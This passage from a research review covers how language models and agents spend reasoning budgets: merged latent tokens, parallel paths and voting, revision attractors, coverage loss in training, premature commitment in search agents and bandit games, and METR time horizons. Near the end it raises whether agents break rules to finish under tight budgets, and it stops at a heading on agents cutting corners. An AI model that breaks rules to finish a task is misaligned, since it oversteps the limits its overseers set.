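The gains also depend on a tight token limit. Tang and colleagues capped every reply at 4,096 tokens, which is short for such problems. Raising the cap to 5,120 lifted the average for untrained written reasoning from 35.8 to 39.6 per cent, close to the 40.5 per cent that untrained Multiplex Thinking reached with 4,096. Soft Thinking with noise led written reasoning by 4.5 points under the 4,096-token cap, but Wu and colleagues, who allowed 32,768 tokens, found a lead of about one point or less. This comparison is rough because the models and tests differ, but it suggests that merged tokens help mainly by fitting more reasoning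 into a limited space. They would then be a remedy for time pressure more than for early commitment.

The results for repeated attempts are more promising. With 1,024 attempts per problem on AIME 2025, the larger model solved about 55 per cent of the problems at least once with Multiplex Thinking, compared with about 40 per cent with ordinary reinforcement learning. The test has 30 problems, so the difference is four or five problems.

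None of this shows that the model pursues several lines of reasoning inside one merged token. Tang and colleagues found that drawing two tokens instead of one raised the AMC 2023 score from 44.7 to 49.6 per cent, so the mixing helps. In their published example, however, many mixed tokens are different wordings of the same thing, such as "ways" and "arrangements". Others, such as "But" and "Because", might begin different thoughts, but the example cannot show whether the model developed both.

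### Drawing a different thought for each attempt

In *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026), the model learns a probability distribution over whole lines of reasoning. It draws a new line of reasoning for each attempt, so one vector no longer has to hold all the alternatives.

A language model first writes several correct solutions to each problem. Each solution is cut into six pieces, and averaging the token vectors in each piece gives six vectors per solution. A generator then learns to turn random noise into sets of six vectors like these, including blends of two solutions to the same problem. At test time, the generator starts each attempt from fresh noise and produces all six vectors together. The original language model, whose weights stay fixed, then writes an answer from them.

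The main comparison is with CODI, which *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes as training a model's continuous thoughts to match the hidden states of a version that reasons in words. CODI produces one fixed set of thoughts per question. With GPT-2, the results were:

| Method | Arithmetic, one attempt | Arithmetic, best of 512 | Harder maths, one attempt | Harder maths, best of 512 |
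|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 36.3% | 63.2% | 4.2% | 40.0% |
| CODI | 29.0% | 52.3% | 3.8% | 28.4% |
| CODI, taught several solutions per problem | 27.4% | 52.0% | 3.5% | 37.0% |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 30.3% | 54.7% | 2.7% | 39.8% |

"Best of 512" is coverage with 512 attempts. On harder maths, the new method nearly matches written reasoning on this measure, using six vectors instead of about 27 tokens. But it does worst of the four on a single attempt. When a model is right less than 3 per cent of the time, some of its successes over 512 attempts may be lucky guesses.

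Drawing a fresh line of reasoning for each attempt also matters less than the design suggests. When Kim and colleagues drew one set of vectors per question and reused it for all 512 attempts, coverage on harder maths fell only from 39.8 to 38.5 per cent, so most of the variety must have come from sampling the words of the answer. Three-quarters of the 11-point improvement over CODI appeared when CODI was trained on several solutions per problem, so the extra solutions seem to have helped more than the new way of representing them.

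The method has not yet worked as well with larger models. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model and longer written solutions, it solved 21.2 per cent of school arithmetic problems on one attempt, compared with 55.3 per cent for written reasoning. Kim and colleagues suggest that six vectors may be too few for the longer solutions. They also point out that people cannot read these vectors as they can written reasoning.

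## Several reasoning paths at once, or one long one

Researchers designed continuous thoughts to carry several lines of reasoning inside one hidden state. A model can also write the lines out separately, which needs no new kind of input and leaves text that people can read. A developer who allows 128,000 tokens for a problem could have the model write one long chain of thought or eight shorter ones. Eight should do better if a few bad tokens at the start can trap a model, while one should do better if the problem takes many steps in a row.

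### Continuing from a failed start

The main experimental argument for separate paths is the "Tunnel Vision" test in *ParaThinker*. A small model had to continue from the openings of its own failed attempts, which ran from 100 to 1,600 tokens, 16 times each. The longer the opening, the worse the model did. The researchers conclude that the early tokens irreversibly commit the model to a path.

That conclusion is too strong, because choosing failed attempts guarantees some decline. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time. After 400 tokens, half of its attempts have an 80 per cent chance of success and the other half have a 20 per cent chance. Four-fifths of the failures will come from the weaker half. New continuations from the first 400 tokens of failed attempts will therefore succeed 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 80 = 32 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for all attempts. The success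 rate keeps falling with longer openings because they separate good attempts from bad ones more clearly.

The same would happen to any solver whose early work affects the result, including one that often recovers. So the fall alone doesn't show that the model is stuck, although its steepness is informative. In the experiment by Carlon and colleagues, Qwen3-14B recovered from a wrong start about a third of the time.

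### Writing eight paths and merging them

As a remedy, *ParaThinker* proposes a model that writes up to eight paths at the same time. Each path starts with a different marker, which the model has learned to associate with a separate attempt. While writing a path, the model can use only the question and that path's earlier tokens. All the paths stop when the first one finishes. The model then writes a summary and a final answer with access to the question and all the paths.

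The summary stage reuses the values the network already computed for each token, so it doesn't have to process the paths again. The network adds a different learned vector to each path's values so that the summary stage can distinguish tokens at the same position in different paths. The researchers collected 6,200 problems with six solutions each and trained the model on two, four or six solutions at a time. They assigned the markers at random, which let the model write eight paths even though its training examples had at most six.

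These are the average scores on four sets of competition problems, with up to 16,000 tokens for each of the eight paths:

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One path, limit of 128,000 tokens | 49.8% | 68.9% |
| One path, best limit tested | 50.9% | 69.5% |
| Majority vote over eight paths | 60.4% | 76.4% |
| ParaThinker, eight paths | 63.2% | 77.0% |

The paper's headline gains over the best single path are 12.3 points for the smaller model and 7.5 for the larger one. Most of each gain comes from making eight attempts, since an ordinary vote already adds 9.5 and 6.9 points. The paper also reports average gains over voting of 4.3 and 2.0 points, but those averages include comparisons with only two paths, where a vote amounts to picking one at random. With eight paths, merging beat voting by 2.8 and 0.6 points. A summary could still be useful where voting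 is impossible, as with an essay or a long program, but the experiments covered only mathematics.

Stopping all eight paths as soon as the first one finished worked best. On AIME 2024, the smaller model scored 48.1 per cent this way and 42.5 per cent when it waited for all eight to finish. The researchers suggest that paths of equal length contribute more evenly to the summary. Stopping early also means that the summary draws mostly on unfinished reasoning.

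The best number of paths depended on how many tokens there were to share. These are the smaller model's scores on AIME 2024:

| Total tokens allowed | One path | Two paths | Four paths | Eight paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 23.5% | 27.1% | 18.1% | 7.9% |
| 32,000 | 28.3% | 34.8% | 38.1% | 35.0% |
| 128,000 | 27.4% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 48.1% |

With 8,000 tokens in total, eight paths get 1,000 each, which is too few for most of these problems. Fewer, longer paths therefore work better when the token budget is tight. Raising the single path's limit beyond 32,000 tokens brought no improvement, but a higher limit doesn't make a model write more, so the bottom row is not a fair test of what 128,000 tokens of continuous reasoning could do.

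When the limit is a deadline in seconds, writing several paths at once can add relatively little time. On one chip serving one request, writing 16 paths took less than twice as long as writing one, because the chip spends most of its time loading the model's parameters from memory, and each load can serve every path. A company whose chips are already busy with other users' requests would save less.

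### When a vote helps and when it hurts

Majority voting depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose that a question has only two plausible answers and that the samples are independent. This is how often the vote is right:

| Number of votes | Each sample right 60% of the time | Each sample right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

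In the right-hand column, 60 per cent of samples make the same mistake, so adding votes makes that mistake more likely to win. Voting can still work when fewer than half the samples are right. If the wrong 60 per cent were split evenly among six answers, the right answer would win a vote of 25 more than nine times in ten.

Real models show both patterns. Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking*, drew up to 128 votes per question and found that, as votes were added, accuracy rose towards 100 per cent on some questions and fell towards zero on others. A test score averages over all the questions, so it can rise even when voting has lowered accuracy on some of them.

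Shared mistakes also limit how much voting can help. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OPE*, sampled a 7-billion-parameter model 256 times on each problem from the 2025 HMMT competition. Coverage, the chance that at least one attempt is correct, kept rising with the number of samples, but the accuracy of the vote levelled off after about 20. The model solved more problems at least once, but too many of its other attempts agreed on wrong answers for the correct ones to win the vote.

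Guo and colleagues' remedy is to have the model write four short outlines, each proposing a different approach, and then one path for each outline. Because the model writes the outlines one after another, it can make each differ from the last, which is impossible when samples are drawn independently. After reinforcement learning, a four-way vote averaged 40.5 per cent on six maths tests, compared with 36.6 for ordinary paths with similar training. Coverage was 50.6 per cent, compared with 47.2.

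However, a single path picked at random also improved, from 35.5 to 38.5 per cent, so most of the gain came from better paths, and perhaps one percentage point came from more varied ones. Across 256 samples, the number of distinct answers per question rose only from 23.5 to 27.6.

In the same experiments, Guo and colleagues also had another model, Qwen3-8B, read the four paths and write a final answer. Before reinforcement learning, at least one of the four ordinary paths was right on 42.3 per cent of questions, but Qwen3-8B's answer was right on 48.1 per cent, so it must have solved some problems that every path had got wrong. A gain from merging paths may therefore come from a fresh attempt by the model that merges them.

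Sampling widely on every question also wastes tokens. Wang and colleagues found the single number of samples per question that gave the best overall score on a test, and then the smallest number that gave the best result on each question. They did this for 84 combinations of four models, seven tests and three ways of choosing the answer. In 79 of them, the average question needed fewer samples than the single number, and in 78 it needed less than half as many. When Qwen3-4B answered MATH-500 by voting, the average question needed 6 per cent of that number.

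For a minority of questions, accuracy keeps rising with more votes, and these questions push up the number of samples used for every question. On many of the others, the model is always right or always wrong, so one sample is as good as a hundred. It is hard to tell beforehand which questions are which. Wang and colleagues trained a small predictor that uses the model's hidden states to choose the number of samples before the model writes anything. This cut waiting time and memory use by more than half and changed accuracy by less than 2 per cent.

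### What one long chain can do

Separate paths can also fail because each one is too short. Mirtaheri and colleagues argue this using a graph puzzle in which the model must decide which of two nodes is connected to a starting node, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

Suppose a model is given the links of two separate paths, A–B–C–D–E–F and U–V–W–X–Y–Z, in random order and with random labels. It must determine whether A is connected to F or to Z. If each reasoning step can look up the neighbours of one node, five look-ups, from A through E, are enough to find the answer.

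Two look-ups give the model no information about the answer. If it looks up A and F, it learns that B is next to A and E is next to F, but A could still lead to either end. Whichever two nodes it chooses, it leaves at least one of the five stages unseen on both paths. Swapping the links at that stage would reverse the answer without changing anything the model saw. The model can therefore only guess, with an even chance of being right, and a majority vote over a million such guesses would be no more accurate.

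That example puts short chains at a disadvantage, because none of them could have covered the whole route. Mirtaheri and colleagues therefore also studied "bridge" graphs, where a short chain can reach the end if it is lucky. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the route has ten stages, and at each one the model must choose between a three-step road and a six-step road that look the same at the junction. A chain of 60 steps always reaches the end. A chain of 30 steps does so only if it picks the short road all ten times, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening.

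If the chains that don't arrive simply guess, each short chain is right about 50.05 per cent of the time. For a vote to be right two times in three, it would need roughly 200,000 short chains. Each further stage would halve a short chain's chance of arriving and quadruple the number of votes needed. In this sense, one long chain can be worth exponentially many short ones. If a program could check each route, about 700 short chains would give an even chance of finding a valid one, though that number would also double with each further stage.

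The exponential result is proved for this look-up model, and nobody has proved that a transformer's reasoning is restricted in the same way. Mirtaheri and colleagues prove a weaker result for transformers. One chain can solve the puzzle if its length can grow as a fixed power of the graph's size. If each chain's length is fixed, a vote among chains does barely better than guessing, even when the number of chains grows as a fixed power of the graph's size. This proof relies on an unproved assumption in complexity theory.

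Their experiments support the look-up model, at least for small networks. They trained tiny transformers on graphs with five junctions and some dead ends. A model trained on records of a full search, including wrong turns, always found a valid route, while a model trained only on the shortest routes never did in this test. On smaller graphs, the shortest-route model's success rate matched the chance of guessing correctly at every junction, and combining samples helped only as much as that chance predicted.

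Reinforcement learning alone led models to write longer chains of reasoning. Mirtaheri and colleagues trained a model on direct routes through three-junction graphs, after which it wrote a valid route 21 per cent of the time. They then trained it repeatedly on its own successful attempts, some of which had recovered from a wrong turn. After four rounds, it wrote longer chains and found a valid route 92 per cent of the time.

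Three models with 32 billion parameters showed a similar threshold. They needed about a thousand tokens, many of which described a general approach, before they did better than guessing. With shorter chains, voting across samples hardly helped. Once the chains were long enough, lengthening them further helped less and less, and extra samples became the better use of tokens.

### Voting on a long calculation

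Graph puzzles are built to need many steps, but many dull tasks need them too. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number, then fed them some of the words and asked for a running total of their numbers. The models didn't have to plan anything, because the instructions specified every step.

Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers in a single reply. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176 at an accuracy of at least 80 per cent, and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. (These are models from 2025.)

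Sinha and colleagues tested whether voting could replace reasoning by sampling Gemma 3 12B many times at each turn without letting it reason. The samples used as many tokens as a chain of thought would have. Voting improved results only slightly and did not match the chain of thought.

Sinha and colleagues measured a surprisingly small gain from voting, even with one number per turn. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and never recovers from a mistake, has an even chance of completing 69 steps. If three samples made their mistakes independently, a majority vote at each step would be right 99.97 per cent of the time, and the model would have an even chance of completing about 2,300 steps. The small gain suggests that the samples often made the same mistake. When each turn contained two numbers, models that answered directly failed almost immediately, so there were few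 right answers to vote for. The voting test used one model, and Sinha and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

### When revising an answer stops helping

A model can also spend more tokens revising a finished answer. This should let it build on earlier work, which independent samples cannot do, but in practice the revisions often stop changing anything important. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati and colleagues, September 2026) attributes this to an attractor, a set of similar answers that the process rarely leaves once it has entered.

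They tested three procedures with three models and three sets of problems, making 27 combinations. In the first procedure, the model summarises its last attempt and tries again. In the second, it criticises its answer and then revises it. In the third, it keeps 12 answers at a time and writes each new one after reading a random few of the old ones. On average, 53.8 per cent of runs had entered an attractor by the fourth round, with a range of 23 to 89 per cent. The procedure that keeps 12 answers usually got stuck soonest.

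An attractor does no harm if it contains the right answer. To estimate how many did harm, Rance and colleagues compared pairs of runs by the same model on the same question. Among pairs where both runs ended in attractors, 15.4 per cent had one attractor with only wrong answers and one that included a right answer. So at least 7.7 per cent of attractors contained only wrong answers on questions the model could have solved. Since 74.7 per cent of runs ended in an attractor, escaping the harmful ones would add at least 5.8 points of accuracy. That minimum is much less alarming than the 53.8 per cent.

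Their remedy is to switch models during the run, since one model may change an answer that another keeps repeating. They replaced GPT-OSS-120B, the strongest of three models, with a random choice among all three at each call. The share of runs that entered an attractor by the fourth round fell by 21 percentage points. The share of problems for which the mixed-model runs produced a correct answer at some point was also 3.3 percentage points higher than for independent samples from the same mixture.

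However, the mixture also abandoned correct answers more often, and GPT-OSS-120B alone usually finished with higher accuracy. A schedule that began with a mixture and gradually favoured the strongest model raised final accuracy by just over two points on two of the problem sets. Rance and colleagues did not test frontier models, which may get stuck less often or in different ways.

### Why training can narrow the range of attempts

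Extra attempts are worth paying for only if they differ, and training a model to reason can make them more alike. To estimate coverage, researchers draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random k of them include at least one success:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If 2 of 10 samples are correct, pass@1 is 20 per cent and pass@5 is 78 per cent.

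Several groups, including Yue and colleagues (2025), found that pass@1 rose during reasoning training while pass@k for large k fell below the original model's. Many researchers blamed reinforcement learning, because it keeps rewarding the approaches that already work. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) point out that the drop in pass@k also occurs when a model only imitates written solutions. They trace it to "forks in the road", places in the training data where the solution takes one of several reasonable directions without giving a reason.

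To test this, they turned Bachmann and Nagarajan's star graphs into word problems about chains of variables. One set of solutions worked forwards from the centre, so the first step was an unexplained choice between two branches. The other worked backwards from the target, which required no choice. Models trained on the backward solutions soon reached nearly perfect scores and kept them. With the forward solutions, pass@1 kept improving, but coverage over many attempts rose and then fell, because the models had become highly confident in one branch at the fork, whether or not it was right. When the forward solutions included a short reason for each choice, coverage did not collapse.

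The arrangement of the training data mattered as well as its variety. Nguyen and colleagues trained models on school arithmetic with half of the solutions in ordinary language and half in Python code. Coverage stayed fairly stable when every problem appeared with both kinds of solution, but eventually dropped sharply when each problem had only one kind, even though the overall mix was the same. The models had learned to favour one approach for each problem, apparently from features unrelated to which approach would work.

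In models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the first word of the reasoning could determine the approach. Making a model begin with "Okay" or "Alright" led to long reasoning with more checking and better results on mathematics, while "To" led to a short, direct solution. On arithmetic in unusual number bases, the models tended to reason too briefly by default, and openings that prompted checking helped a lot. On questions about capital cities, they reasoned too much, and a direct opening worked better. These results are better evidence for early commitment than the failed openings, because the experimenters changed a single word and did not select attempts by their outcome.

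It also suggests a remedy that takes little compute. Nguyen and colleagues started each attempt with a word drawn at random from the model's eight most probable first tokens. On school arithmetic, this recovered much of the coverage that two models, of about 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, had lost in training. Raising the temperature, which adds randomness at every token, worked less well. The training had apparently made the other approaches unlikely without erasing them. The result may not carry over to large models trained mainly by reinforcement learning.

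### Parallel modes and teams of agents

Current systems can combine long reasoning with several parallel paths. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Parallel-R1* that in 2025 Google partly credited parallel thinking for Gemini's success at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Their own model reasons in a single line until it writes a marker that opens a parallel section. It then explores several paths separately, summarises them and continues from the summary. It can do this several times in one answer.

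Teaching a model to reason along several paths at once was difficult because almost nobody writes that way, so there was little text to learn from. When Zheng and colleagues asked a capable model for examples, it produced the right format for 84 per cent of school arithmetic problems and for none of a set of harder ones. They therefore taught the format on easy problems and used reinforcement learning on harder ones. The resulting model was 8.4 per cent more accurate than one trained by reinforcement learning to reason in a single line.

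Early in training, the model used the branches to look for a solution, and later to check one it had already found. On AIME 2025, a version that used parallel paths for only part of its training scored 25.6 per cent, a relative gain of 42.9 per cent over the baseline, or about two more problems solved.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Parallel Reasoner*, used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model to divide up problems itself, without copying a stronger model. They report gains of up to 24.5 per cent and answers up to 4.6 times faster. Earlier models of this kind reverted to a single line of reasoning in more than 30 per cent of test cases, so a system described as parallel may not be reasoning in parallel on a given question.

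Teams of agents can combine long reasoning with parallel paths on a larger scale, with each agent working through many steps at the same time as the others. Mathematics suits large teams because a computer can check a finished proof. The team needs only one agent to find a valid proof, even if most fail or repeat each other's mistakes. Most office work has no such check, so a team has to rely on its members to notice problems.

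## Agents that settle on one reading of the evidence

An agent repeatedly chooses an action, such as a search, and reads the result before choosing the next. Early commitment can do more harm here than in a maths problem. A model that starts a maths problem badly still has the whole problem in its prompt, but an agent has only the pages it chose to open, and it chose them based on its first reading of the question.

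In an invented example, an agent must find the home country of the director of *The Glass Harbour*, the film with Ida Berg. Two films have that title. Berg starred in the 1962 original, which had a Norwegian director, but the first search returns the 1994 remake.

| Step | Agent's reasoning | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need the film's director | Search for "The Glass Harbour" | Article on the 1994 film, directed by Peter Hale |
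| 2 | I need Hale's birthplace | Search for "Peter Hale" | Hale comes from Leeds |
| 3 | I should check where Leeds is | Search for "Leeds" | Leeds is a city in England |
| 4 | I have the answer | Finish | "England" |

Steps 2 and 3 can't contradict step 1, because the agent based both searches on it. The evidence against its reading is in the article on the 1962 film, which the agent never opens. The agent could still catch the mistake by looking for Berg in the cast of the 1994 film, but only if it treated Hale as a guess to check. Running the agent ten times may not help, because if every run opens the 1994 article first, all ten will probably answer "England".

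### Comparing hidden states across runs

In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta (2026) looked for signs of this settling inside the model. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, answered 100 questions from HotpotQA, a test whose questions require facts from more than one article. Half were yes-or-no comparisons and half needed at least two retrievals. The agent attempted each question ten times, with up to 25 steps per attempt. Each step had a thought, an action and a result, as in the table.

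Mehta recorded the hidden state h at the end of the fourth step in each run and averaged the cosine similarity over all 45 pairs of runs:

$$\text{Sim} = \frac{1}{45} \sum_{i<j} \cos(h_i, h_j)$$

If a model reads different pages in different runs but reaches nearly the same hidden state, it may have settled on an interpretation that no longer depends on what it read. Mehta calls this "representational commitment" and tested whether it predicts consistent behaviour, measured mainly by how much the number of steps varied between runs. Runs of 12 and 13 steps count as consistent, unlike runs of 5 and 25.

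Questions with more similar hidden states had more consistent runs. The correlation between similarity and variation was −0.35, so similarity accounted for about 12 per cent of the differences in consistency between questions. Two other models showed the same pattern on HotpotQA. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, Llama's correlation reached −0.83 at the third step but had vanished by the fourth, so a monitor would have to measure similarity at the right step.

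A simpler explanation is that the runs had read the same pages. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted consistency better than the hidden states did, with a correlation of −0.63, and once Mehta accounted for it, the hidden states added nothing measurable. The hidden states also didn't predict consistency on questions that needed several retrievals, where the link would matter most (the correlation was −0.02). Mehta attributes this to agents settling on wrong readings of hard questions, but an agent that has settled on a wrong reading should also behave consistently.

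Mehta also trained a classifier to separate consistent questions from inconsistent ones using the hidden states at step four. Its best AUROC was 0.97. AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen consistent question above a randomly chosen inconsistent one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 0.97 covers only the most and least consistent fifths of the questions and excludes the middle 60 per cent, which are harder to sort. When Mehta divided all the questions at the median, the best of five versions scored 0.85. A version that used only the average similarity at the layer with the strongest correlation scored 0.55.

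### Consistent and wrong

Even a perfect score would mean only that the classifier could predict whether the agent was consistent, not whether it was right. Among the hard questions, those that Llama answered consistently but wrongly had an average similarity of 0.935, compared with 0.903 for those it answered correctly, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The scoring makes this comparison less certain. Mehta's main analysis required the expected wording to appear in the answer, which put accuracy at 70 per cent and left 23 questions wrong in all ten runs. A later experiment with 100 HotpotQA questions also accepted close matches, and accuracy was 92 per cent, with only four questions consistently wrong. Some of the answers marked wrong in the first analysis may therefore have been right, which would explain why their hidden states looked the same.

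In the later experiment, the agent was consistently right on 89 questions, consistently wrong on four and mixed on seven. Consistency was good evidence of a correct answer here, since 89 of the 93 consistent answers were right, but further runs would probably not have exposed the four mistakes. On harder questions, the share of consistent mistakes could be much larger. Ding (2026) warns in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that when several models judge an answer, neither agreement among the judges nor agreement among one model's samples reliably indicates that the answer is correct.

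The later experiment also tested whether an instruction could make the agent commit. In some runs, Mehta told the agent after step three to choose a strategy and not change it. In others, the agent got filler text of the same length, which happened to include statements that there was no urgency and that it could work at its own pace. The number of steps varied 28 per cent less with the instruction than with the filler, but only 15 per cent less than with no added text, and the 15 per cent difference may be due to chance. Accuracy was 92.3 per cent with no added text, 90.0 with the filler and 90.8 with the instruction, and none of these differences was clear. Since the agent already got most questions right, the test could hardly have shown a benefit from taking more time.

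A signal that an agent has not settled could still help decide which questions should get more attempts. Mehta tried this on 150 harder questions from another test, MuSiQue, where a single run was right 59 per cent of the time. Voting over several runs raised accuracy by 9 points overall and by 30 points on the questions with inconsistent runs. Using the hidden states to direct extra runs to unsettled questions was 1.5 to 3.5 points more accurate than giving every question the same number of runs. But a simpler method, which looks only at the answers and stops once they agree, did at least as well beyond three runs, and the hidden states had an advantage only at about two runs. The hidden states also had to come from the last step, because step four was too early to be useful on these longer tasks.

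### Answering before the details arrive

A chatbot can also commit too early when a user explains a task over several messages. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split instructions from standard tests into pieces. One problem says that Jay can build 20 snowballs an hour, that 2 melt every 15 minutes, and that he wants 60. In the split version, the first message asks only how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The rate, the target and the melting come in later messages. A model that answers once it has the rate and the target will say three hours. The melting removes 8 snowballs an hour, so the right answer is five.

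The experiment covered 15 models and six kinds of task, with 600 instructions and more than 200,000 simulated conversations. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The models did not know that more information was coming. Scores fell by an average of 39 per cent compared with giving the full instruction at once. These are some of the results:

| Model | Maths, all at once | Maths, in pieces | Database queries, all at once | Database queries, in pieces |
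|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.7% | 70.7% | 93.0% | 46.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.2% | 64.3% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| o3 | 81.6% | 63.1% | 92.0% | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 67.3% | 92.1% | 31.5% |

Models that got all the reworded pieces in one message kept 95 per cent of their original performance, so the rewording did not cause the drop. Laban and colleagues explain that a model could answer after every message and got credit for its best attempt, so the scoring did not penalise answering too soon. The two models trained to reason at length, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Their replies were about a third longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

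Most of the loss in performance came from unreliability. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and compared a model's good runs (the 90th percentile) with its bad ones (the 10th). The good runs were only about 16 per cent worse than with full instructions, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models could often do the task, but they sometimes made an early assumption and built on it. Laban and colleagues identify four causes: answering before all the details have been given, relying too much on earlier wrong answers, neglecting the middle of the conversation, and writing too much.

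The best evidence that earlier text in a conversation harms a model's performance comes from a test in which the user repeated every detail in a final message. GPT-4o then scored 76.6 per cent, up from 59.1 without the repetition. When the same list of details came in the first message, it scored 90.9. It had all the information in both cases, so the 14-point difference must be due to the earlier conversation, which included its own failed attempts. Splitting an instruction into just two messages was enough to make GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini much less reliable.

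*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) explains the problem differently. When an instruction is incomplete, a model guesses what a typical user would want and gives a provisional answer, which is often more helpful than refusing or asking endless questions. Performance drops because the guess does not fit the particular user. Rewriting the user's messages to make the intent explicit recovered much of the lost performance. This explanation is compatible with early commitment, since a provisional answer does little harm if the model abandons it when new details arrive.

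Newer models do somewhat better. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test in early 2026 on models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6, and the average loss fell from 39 to 33 per cent. On Python programming, some models lost only 10 to 20 per cent. When a conversation goes wrong, the researchers advise users to have the model summarise all their requests and to start a new conversation from that summary.

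### Sticking with the best option so far

In HotpotQA, it is hard to tell how much more an agent should have searched. Gambling games called bandit problems make this measurable. An agent chooses among several buttons, each of which pays out at random around its own hidden average. It has a fixed number of presses to earn as much as possible. If it always presses the button that has paid best so far, it may never discover a better one.

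A standard method, the upper confidence bound, gives each button a score that combines its average payout so far with a bonus for being little tried:

$$U_a = \bar{r}_a + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_a}}$$

Here t is the total number of presses and n is the number of times that button has been pressed. Suppose that after 20 presses, the red button has given an average reward of 0.5 over 16 presses and the blue one 0.1 over two. Red scores 1.11 and blue scores 1.83, so the method tries blue again, even though red has the higher average.

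In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave such games to three versions of Gemma2, an open Google model, with 50 presses per game. In games with ten buttons, the smallest model (2 billion parameters) tried only four on average, and the larger two (9 and 27 billion) tried six or seven. They rarely tried a new button after the first ten presses. Without written reasoning, all three models tried only two or three buttons.

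The largest model explored too little even when it had a better method. Schmied and colleagues told it to calculate the upper confidence bounds and act on them, and it identified the right button in 87 per cent of its calculations. After those correct calculations, it pressed that button only 21 per cent of the time, and more often chose the best of the buttons it had already tried. When the researchers made it try every button once at the start, it played almost as well as the standard method, so it could use evidence well once it had enough.

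After reinforcement learning on its own reasoning and the rewards it earned, the smallest model tried about half the buttons, up from 40 per cent. An extra reward for trying a new button raised this to 70 per cent. Time pressure also affected performance, because the prompt asked for short reasoning and the model had only 256 tokens per turn. Doubling the token limit during training brought the 2-billion-parameter model up to the level of the trained 9-billion-parameter model, while lowering the limit made performance worse.

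However, an agent can earn a higher average reward even if it commits too early more often. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) also found that training improved models' results on bandit problems, but the trained models stopped exploring sooner and more often permanently abandoned the best option. In a given game, they tended to choose the best option either almost always or hardly ever. Such an agent can earn more on average than a cautious one and still fail badly in games where its early results are misleading.

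Both studies used bandit problems with no lasting consequences, and Gemma2 is a small model from 2024. The studies are therefore better evidence about the behavior that training rewards than about how often a current agent explores too little.

### What long tasks show about recovery

AI agents can now complete much longer tasks than before, which suggests that they don't generally get stuck on their first reading of the evidence, since agents that did should struggle with long tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to do it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models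 on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

An agent is unlikely to finish a day's programming without correcting some of its own mistakes. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), attributed the early progress partly to greater reliability and self-awareness in carrying out tasks. But the horizon does not measure recovery from mistakes separately. If fatal errors occur at a constant rate, a 27-hour horizon implies one about every 39 hours of human work. An agent could achieve this by rarely making mistakes, or by making one every hour and nearly always noticing it.

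If fatal errors occurred at a constant rate, the horizon for 80 per cent success would be about a third of the horizon for 50 per cent. The 2025 paper found that it was only about a fifth, so failure depended less on task length than this simple model predicts. Some attempts may have gone wrong near the start, whatever the length of the task, but the same pattern would appear if some tasks were too hard for the models.

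The kind of task matters more. A program that fails a test gives the agent evidence against its first idea, whereas nothing in the search for Peter Hale's birthplace would have done so. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of differences between its original tasks and real work, according to which a computer can score every task and very few are "punishing". An agent that makes an early mistake on such a task can often try again, which it could not do after sending a wrong payment. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents do substantially worse when evaluators judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

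The long horizons are also uncertain. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed about 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. These tasks differ from METR's in many ways, so early commitment may not explain the gap, but they are probably a better guide to work in which nobody has written a test for the right answer.

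Another difference on Witkin's list is that few of the original tasks required the agent to use a limited resource efficiently. The horizons therefore provide little evidence about how agents behave when time or tokens are running out, including whether they break rules to finish.

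## Deadlines and shrinking budgets: when agents cut corners

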